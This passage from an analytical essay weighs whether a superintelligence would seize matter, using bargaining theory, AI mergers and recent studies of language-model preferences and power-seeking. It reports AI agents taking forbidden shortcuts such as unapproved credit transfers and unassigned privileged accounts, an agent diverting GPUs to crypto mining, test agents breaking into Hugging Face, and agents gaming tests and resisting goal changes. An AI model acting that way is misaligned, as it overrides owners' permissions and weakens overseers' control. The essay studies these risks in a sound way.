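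They argue that a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would help the AI only at people's expense. They propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract in which people and AIs promise not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each bargain makes both sides a little better off, and whoever attacks loses the gains from all future bargains.

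This argument seems good when applied to AIs that people can still hurt and that still need people. Salib and Goldstein limit it to such "moderate-power" systems, whose abilities are roughly human, with a wide margin either way. They set aside "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity and may neither need anything from it nor risk anything by attacking it. Bostrom's superintelligence is one of these if its victory is certain. The prospect of many years of trade doesn't deter it, because in the example with X and Y, n years of trade bring in at most 3n units, while the seized tonne makes 100n. Property rights protect its partner only if somebody can enforce them against it.

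Salib and Goldstein add that even some superintelligent systems may not count as high-power for a long time. People may stay better at a few valuable tasks, and they may keep a comparative advantage even after losing every absolute advantage. Comparative advantage helps people only if the AI can't take the resources they live on. If it can, people need an absolute advantage in using those resources, and we can roughly estimate how far they are from losing it.

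If crops store 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, a field needs 10,000 watts of light to supply one person with 100 watts of food. Solar panels that are 20% efficient would turn the same light into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough for two B200 chips. It isn't obvious whether the person or the two chips would do more useful work today. But if chips became 1,500 times as efficient, about a hundredth of what Landauer's limit seems to allow at room temperature, the field could power computing equal to 3,000 of today's B200s. A superintelligence that cared only about output would keep the person fed only if they were worth more to it than all 3,000.

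## Conflict and merger between powers that can resist

The choice between trade and seizure changes if the other side might win a fight. Premise 6 of the 1997 argument assumes that the superintelligence can take the matter it wants, but two superintelligences of similar strength would each have reason to doubt that it could take the other's matter.

McCluskey thought this doubt should prevent a first strike. An attacker can't know what defences its opponent has hidden or will invent once the war starts, so "only omniscient powers should feel confident about striking first". Finney had written the day before that attacks usually leave resentful survivors who strike back once they can, but he expected nanotechnology to be thorough enough to leave none. He imagined grey goo that destroys everything in a region and then decomposes into useful raw materials. McCluskey's point applies even to this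 weapon, because the attacker has to know which regions to destroy.

### The odds at which an attack pays

Suppose two powers can agree to take half of everything each, or one can attack, winning everything with probability p and otherwise ending up with nothing. Attacking is the same gamble as risking a million tonnes of matter to double it. It is the better choice when p is above 0.5 if the attacker's values are linear in the amount of matter, or above about 0.71 if they grow with its square root.

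McCluskey's conclusion is therefore too strong, since an attacker needs only good odds, not omniscience. It may attack even if it is unsure of the odds. If a power with linear values thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 95% or 25%, it has a 60% chance overall of getting everything, which it would still prefer to a certain half. It may want to spy on its rival before deciding, though.

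War also destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. If it destroys 40% of everything, the attacker needs about an 83% chance of winning to prefer war to the agreement with linear values, and about 91% with square-root values. If it destroys more than half, even certain victory is worse than the agreement.

### Attack and settlement

Bishop thought it much easier to settle a new star system than to wipe out every rival in an old one, and added that an established colony is much easier to defend than to attack.

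Distance helps the defender. A power four light-years from its rival sees the rival as it was four years ago. If its fleet travels at half the speed of light, the attack arrives eight years after launch. By then the rival has had twelve years to build defences that the attacker didn't know about when it launched.

Hitting a known target may be fairly easy. A one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light has about as much energy as three billion tonnes of TNT. But the attacker would also have to find everything the rival had hidden in the system, because the rival could rebuild from a single self-copying machine.

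Settlement can't replace conquest forever, because the number of reachable stars is limited and the rival is settling them too. If Bishop is right that colonies are easy to defend, the best time to attack a rival is before it has any. The "budding" superintelligence in Bostrom's cost-benefit analysis is at this stage, so on Bishop's argument, established powers are much safer from attack than new ones.

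### Why rational powers would fight at all

With linear values, a side with a 70% chance of winning would do better by attacking than by accepting half of everything, as long as the war destroys little. But war need not follow, because the weaker side could offer more than half. The table shows which shares for the stronger side would leave both sides at least as well off as such a war would.

| Share of everything that war destroys | Linear values | Square-root values |
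|---|---|---|
| None | Exactly 70% | 49% to 91% |
| 10% | 63% to 73% | 44% to 92% |
| 40% | 42% to 82% | 29% to 95% |

The more a war would destroy, the wider the range of agreements both sides would accept. If each side values resources by their square root, the range is wide even if war destroys nothing, because both would rather have a fixed share than gamble for everything.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight when some agreement would leave both better off. In his example, two players can agree to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average, so both players prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. To explain a war between rational states, one therefore has to identify what stops them from agreeing on such a split.

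Private information is one possible obstacle to a deal. If each player is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon argued that fully rational players with the same information would agree on the odds, so disagreement must come from something one of them knows and the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger or more willing to fight than it is, and revealing a war plan may ruin it.

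Suppose one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and each side would win a war half the time. War would cost the side making the demand 10% of the total. It would cost the other side anything from 0 to 40%, and only the other side knows how much. In Fearon's model, the best demand is 65% of the total, which leads to war 37.5% of the time. A demand of 50% would always be accepted, but it is worth less on average. Talking first doesn't help, because the other side would claim that war costs it very little whether or not this was true.

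States may also be unable to commit to an agreement. Fearon compared them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each side wins 70% of the time if it strikes first and 30% if the other does, and each side loses 10% of the total by fighting, whoever wins. Each then needs at least 60% of the total to be content not to strike. No split can give both sides that much, even though both would prefer an equal split to a war.

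A change in relative strength can cause the same problem. Suppose the whole future is worth 100 to each side, each year is worth about 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 10. A rising power would win a war 30% of the time this year but 60% of the time from next year on. If its rival attacks now, the rival can expect 70 − 10 = 60. If the rival waits, the rising power will soon demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the rival about 30. The rising power could offer the rival all of this year's value, but that adds only about 1. A promise to keep its later demands modest would solve the problem if the rival could rely on it, but nobody can enforce it.

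In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because of the terms it would otherwise have to accept in peacetime, not because it expects to be attacked later. The United States was in a similar position when it alone had the atomic bomb. Bostrom recalled in the 1997 thread that John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell had favoured a pre-emptive strike on the Soviet Union, and remarked that it didn't happen.

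Fearon's remaining explanation, which he found less convincing, is that some stakes are indivisible. Two princes can't both be king of Spain. But states can usually compensate each other with money or other concessions, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. This makes sense, because a lottery with the same odds as a war would be better for both sides than fighting if the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

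Matter is easy to divide, so indivisible stakes would rarely prevent a settlement between superintelligences. But matter is also a source of power. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it feared he would use them to press for more, and war followed. A superintelligence that gave up a planet would similarly give its rival the means to demand another. Fearon found that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes the odds of winning, so small, gradual transfers might avoid war.

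When powers are very unequal, however, the most the weaker side can get by bargaining is a share equal to its chance of winning plus the stronger side's losses from war, and both may be close to zero. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, therefore applies Fearon's model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. He expects the commitment problem to be especially bad between such AIs and people, because AI abilities can grow suddenly.

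### Inspecting each other's code

Two superintelligences might avoid some of these problems by reading each other's programs. They would probably also predict better than human leaders do. That could help a lot, because Fearon suspected that limited ability to analyse a complicated war might cause more disagreement about relative strength than secret information does.

Theorists study inspection with "program games", in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls such early designs brittle because they require an exact match. Later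 designs relax this requirement, but language models playing such games have behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

The ability to make commitments can also cause war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, warns that several parties could lock in incompatible demands. If two powers each commit irrevocably to fight unless they get at least 70% of what is in dispute, they will fight, even if each can read the other's code clearly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that renegotiate in such cases, but both sides must have written their programs that way before the clash.

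Real inspection would be harder than in these games, where nobody can submit a fake program. A superintelligence could hand over a harmless program and keep running another. Even the real program may be difficult to understand. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares reading an AI's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. A superintelligence would be better at interpreting code, but its rival would also be better at writing code that misleads. An inspector also couldn't tell from a mind's code how many weapons it has hidden, unless the code came with the mind's memories and nobody had edited them.

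A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that outsiders can't read, could let the two sides share secrets without giving them away. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies this to an inventor who needs to describe an idea to a buyer but fears that the buyer will take it without paying. Each sends an AI agent into the enclave, and the agents exchange the information and agree on a price. If the agents are perfectly loyal and the enclave is secure enough to protect an idea of that value, the inventor's agent reveals everything. Two superintelligences could compare their war plans in the same way. But with half the universe at stake, it would be worth a huge effort to break into the enclave, and each side would suspect the other of tampering with it.

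Inspection therefore seems more promising for revealing private values and intentions than for finding hidden weapons. It could also reduce the commitment problem if each side could verify that the other had its promises built in and couldn't remove them. Inspection alone wouldn't remove the advantage of striking first, which depends on weapons and distances.

### A negotiated merger

Bostrom had allowed for agreement from the start, predicting on 27 August 1997 that two nanotech powers would either negotiate a merger or fight until the stronger obliterated the weaker. If they failed to merge, he thought they could remain separate only if neither could be confident of being the stronger, or if the stronger had an absolute ethical prohibition against attacking. He had already accepted, then, that uncertainty like McCluskey's could prevent an attack, although he evidently didn't expect it to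 last.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, described how two AIs could merge by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their value functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Merged human companies have to keep supervising managers who may have other aims, but the two AIs only need to check the new AI's values while they are building it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggested that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

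Maximising the weighted average can leave one AI with nothing. Suppose one AI wants diamond, the other wants paperclips, and both have linear values. If diamond gets a weight of 0.6 and paperclips 0.4, each tonne of matter is worth more as diamond, so the successor makes only diamond. The paperclip-maker wouldn't agree to this. The two AIs could draw lots for the weights, or give the successor a fixed rule for dividing the matter. The problem doesn't arise with square-root values, because the same weights lead the successor to turn about 69% of the matter into diamond and 31% into paperclips.

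A merger is most attractive when some arrangement suits both sides. For example, diamond paperclips might give each AI 80% of the value of its favourite material. If each AI rules half the matter and makes only what it likes best, each achieves 50% of its possible value, whereas a successor that turns all the matter into diamond paperclips gives each 80%.

Merging doesn't protect either side's computers, because the successor will dismantle them if their matter can do more for the combined values. Bostrom predicted much the same outcome for conquest, but in a merger both sides have agreed to it. An AI that valued its own machines for their own sake could ask that the successor value them too, but that value would compete with the successor's others.

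A merger also doesn't protect computers that belong to others. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live comfortably on their property among far more capable robots if the robots used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, points out that AIs which can merge don't need such laws. An AI that lets people shut it down might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't.

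To merge safely, each side has to verify the successor's values and check that the other side has handed over all its assets. Whoever transfers its weapons first is briefly vulnerable to the other, so the two would probably transfer them in many small steps. Dai noted that minds which can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to share values, with a trusted third party to verify the change, but there is no third party once only two groups are left.

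AIs may also lack value functions that they can average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that if AIs don't have explicit value functions, talk of merging their values is not much better than talk of merging people's values. Premise 1 assumes that the superintelligence has values that rank physical states, but it doesn't require that anyone can write them down.

### Whether simple values lose

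If powers neither merge nor destroy one another, competition may determine which powers, with which values, control most of the matter. Forste suspected that an entity whose values were trivial to translate into a physical description would "quickly succumb" to entities with more complex values and less predictable outcomes. If so, diamond-makers would be unlikely to gain control of much matter.

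He didn't explain why complex values would win. Unpredictability is useful in a conflict, but a system with simple values can be unpredictable too. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the goal is simple, and the best defence against a clever opponent is to play at random. Complex values can also lead to simple futures, as *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a competition of this kind. In the model, "seeds" land at stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony acts independently, and that nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied stars. He also assumes that expansion has gone on long enough for selection to determine what happens at the frontier.

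The colonists at the frontier are then those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. If their numbers were still growing, some of their descendants could give up a little growth for more speed and pull ahead. So at a stable frontier, on average, only one of the seeds launched from a star survives to settle another. This selects for behaviour that favours speed, whether the values behind it are simple or complex. It also leaves a lot of matter unused, because the few colonists who fall far behind would rather catch up than stay and build.

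In Hanson's model the first seed to arrive keeps the star, so the model can't show whether anyone would gain by seizing an occupied one. In 1998 Dai asked him whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that somebody would have to work out a model.

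Carl Shulman later compared two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can also expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives later. Their probes only have to carry some extra instructions. If the extra load slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be 0.01 light-years behind after a journey of 10 billion light-years.

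Shulman's argument depends on different assumptions from Hanson's. His probes use error-correcting codes to copy their values almost perfectly, so there is little variation for selection to act on. The expansion of the universe limits how far they can go, so a tiny difference in speed never has time to become decisive. The Eudaimonians must also be patient enough to postpone what they want, and able to hold the stars they reach without using all their resources on defence. *Space races* adds that Hanson's colonists make short journeys over many generations, whereas long-range settlement involves few generations and so gives selection less opportunity to act.

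For designed minds that can check their own copies, Shulman's assumption about copying seems more plausible than Hanson's assumption that values drift. Coordination could also change the result, since Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate. But in an uncoordinated race, even the Eudaimonians have to behave much like Locusts until the race is over. If they spared an inhabited star system whose matter could have helped launch faster probes, they would lose some ground to rivals who used it.

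## Whether present AI systems behave as the argument assumes

Every agent discussed so far, from the diamond-maker to the Locusts, has stipulated values. Present AI systems are mostly language models, which developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks, without writing a value function into them. Only experiments can show whether these models have fixed values that rank physical states, as premise 1 requires, and whether they take resources that nobody gave them.

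### Choosing between two outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Because a model's answers can vary, they asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted an average value and a spread to each outcome and tested how well these predicted choices left out of the fitting.

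The predictions were better for more capable models. In the largest models, the chance that three random outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) was below 1%, compared with 25% if each preference were decided by a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

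This is evidence for part of premise 1, since a cyclic ranking has no best state and these rankings have very few cycles. But the models ranked short sentences, and ranking arrangements of matter is a very different task.

It is less clear whether the values are *fixed*. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences, as Bostrom would predict. But Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by training it to match a simulated citizens' assembly. They also found that GPT-4o discounts delayed money hyperbolically, as people do, and that this pattern fits larger models better. Suppose an agent values a delayed sum in proportion to 1/(1 + 0.1t), where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months. If both payments are a year further away, it prefers the $1,200, but it will switch to the $1,000 as the date approaches, so its ranking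 of the same two histories changes over time.

The content of the preferences gives little support to the rest of the 1997 argument. When the experimenters varied a quantity, such as the number of lives saved in a country, the values the models assigned often fitted a logarithmic curve very well, with each doubling adding the same value. An agent that valued matter this way would risk much less to gain the second half of the universe than one that valued it linearly. Larger models also tended strongly to reject outcomes in which an AI gains power through physical force, although some capable models were exceptions. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can learn to give acceptable answers without learning to act on them.

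### Acting on a preference

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. A model might choose between converting 20 temperatures and converting 40, or between two questions from the website Quora. They used "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose, whether or not the model feels anything.

On the Quora questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. On a set of professional tasks, the trend depended on several models that strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a certain position. Without them, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include those models because a choice is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair as a test of premise 1, but it leaves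 open whether capability brings coherence on tasks like these or a few weak models produce the trend.

The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers the asker wouldn't like. They preferred abstract reflection to nearly everything real people had asked. Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences arose without anyone intending them. Bostrom had allowed for values that arise by accident, but a preference for writing essays about memory and silence doesn't require taking other people's computers.

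Other studies are less favourable to premise 1. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found only moderate coherence, according to Wang and colleagues. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) distinguish coherence about the economic content of a choice from indifference to features that shouldn't matter. They warn that a model that ranks plainly worse options below better ones may still lack a stable preference.

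The most direct challenge comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and the values they fitted predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then entered the models in writing competitions and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. Other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

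| Text compared | With | Share of decided pairs won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Written for an outcome the model ranks high | Written for an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Written after an appeal to try hard | Written without the appeal | 76.8% |
| Written after "you are world-class" | Written after "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome on offer | 40.5% |

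The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but the prospect of an outcome they ranked high made no detectable difference. Their writing was no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than with no outcome offered.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor. They didn't ignore the promise entirely, since their work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, but training against helping with harm could alone explain that drop. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the newest and most expensive models. Still, Bostrom's argument requires values that guide what a system does, so a ranking that a model gives when asked but that doesn't affect its work isn't enough.

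### Consistency over long tasks

Rearranging matter would take a very long series of actions, so consistency in one-word answers may be a poor guide. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it always gives the same wrong answer, and partly variance if its answers vary. The share of error due to variance measures how inconsistent the model's failures are.

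In science questions, programming and tests of safety-related attitudes, failures became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Longer attempts at a given problem were also less consistent than shorter ones, so the greater difficulty of long problems does not fully explain the pattern. The effect of model size depended on the task. In one family of models, larger models failed more consistently on easy questions, but were no more consistent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest ones.

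In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

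The measure is a proportion, so it may make the trend with model size look worse than it is. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.20 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. Variance rises from 50% to 80% of the error, even though it falls in absolute terms. The experiments also measure error against an answer that somebody else chose, so they don't show what a model would pursue if it had aims of its own. A model could also vary its actions and still achieve its aim, as a strong chess program can vary its moves from game to game and still win.

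Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that consistent error could dominate if the training objective itself is wrong, because more capable models would then reliably pursue the wrong thing. They also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number, but they consider this impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone. A superintelligence could still average over many plans before acting on one.

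### Experiments on taking resources

An agent might take a computer just because it needs one to finish a job, even if it has no overall ranking of physical states. Several experiments have tested for this behaviour.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. In one task, a cloud service is running out of budget, and the agent can move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, a job has to run on graphics processors before a deadline, and the agent can submit the job from a privileged account it wasn't assigned. The tasks were meant to be ordinary because earlier tests, including the InstrumentalEval benchmark, had often covered only one kind of behaviour or put the models under special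 pressure.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took it in 57 of their runs, or 17%, while the other eight models took it in about 2% of theirs. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

This pattern fits an agent that takes resources as a means to an end. An agent that wanted credits for their own sake would have no reason to leave the other team's credits alone just because an official route was open. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that the behaviour could come from simple persistence with a task rather than strategic planning against people.

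Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found similarly low rates. They put seven models in charge of a Linux machine for a total of 2,800 maintenance tasks and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including acquiring resources the task didn't need. After correcting the automated judges' scores against human labels, they estimated rates between 0 and about 5% per model. The judges caught every case when the experimenters told the models to seek power, so the low rates probably aren't due to the judges missing cases. Gaming the task's tests and resisting changes of goal were more pronounced problems.

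Even a 5% rate matters for a system that does thousands of jobs, because an agent that faced 100 independent temptations at that rate would have an over 99% chance of giving in at least once. However, the tasks were built to contain a temptation, and most office work presumably contains fewer.

### The cryptocurrency miner

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work, had, among other things, diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, though no prompt had asked for this and no task required it. Its developers discovered this by accident, when a firewall flagged suspicious activity from the servers on which they were training the agent. They first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but when they compared the alerts with their training logs, they found that the agent was responsible.

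The developers called such behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools. Theorists of instrumental convergence would point out that money helps with many goals, but the developers named no goal that the coins would have served, and mining took computing power away from the agent's own training. The agent may simply have reproduced behaviour it had picked up from text, since programs on badly guarded servers often mine coins. The developers also gave no rate for the behaviour, because they were describing an incident and not a controlled experiment.

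The processors were already part of the training system, so the agent misused hardware that people had provided for another purpose. This is a minor example of indifference to what the owner wants, but the agent did not seek out somebody else's computer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Such a case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its account in August as the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

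These agents didn't treat somebody else's ownership of the computers as a sufficient reason to stay out. This supports premise 3 for some present systems in some circumstances. It also modestly supports premise 6, because it shows that agents far short of superintelligence can sometimes get into computers whose owners want to keep them out.

The agents gained access to Hugging Face's computers but did not take the hardware. They were taking a test, and if they broke in only to do better on it, this would be a small-scale example of the instrumental reason for intrusion, and that reason would have disappeared once the test was over. The incident provides no evidence that any agent preferred a certain arrangement of matter and wanted as much of it as possible.

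Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument can fairly infer that a system can intrude on other people's computers without being designed to be greedy, and a sceptic that it can do so without fixed values that rank physical states, since an interest in doing well in one test would be enough. The sceptic's point weakens the argument more than it reduces the danger, because Premise 1 matters for the conclusion that a system would go on to convert everything it could reach, but a break-in can do harm even if Premise 1 is false.

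### Observations that would test premise 1

Any behaviour is optimal under some value function over histories, so experimenters have to fix the value function before they look at the behaviour. They could estimate a system's ranking of outcomes from one set of choices and use it to predict what the system does in long tasks of a different kind. The results would support premise 1 if the system kept working towards the outcomes it ranked high, found another way when blocked, and gave up other rewards to reach them. They would weaken it if more capable systems still changed their rankings with the order or wording of the options, or if the outcomes they ranked high did not affect their work even when they had good evidence that the outcomes were real.

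Researchers could also watch what an agent does after it finishes its task. An agent that needs computers only for the task should stop acquiring them, while one with an open-ended use for matter should continue. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this when they gave models "free time" with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more with the time. But each session lasted at most ten turns inside a sealed container, so even a model disposed to acquire more computers would have had little chance to do so.
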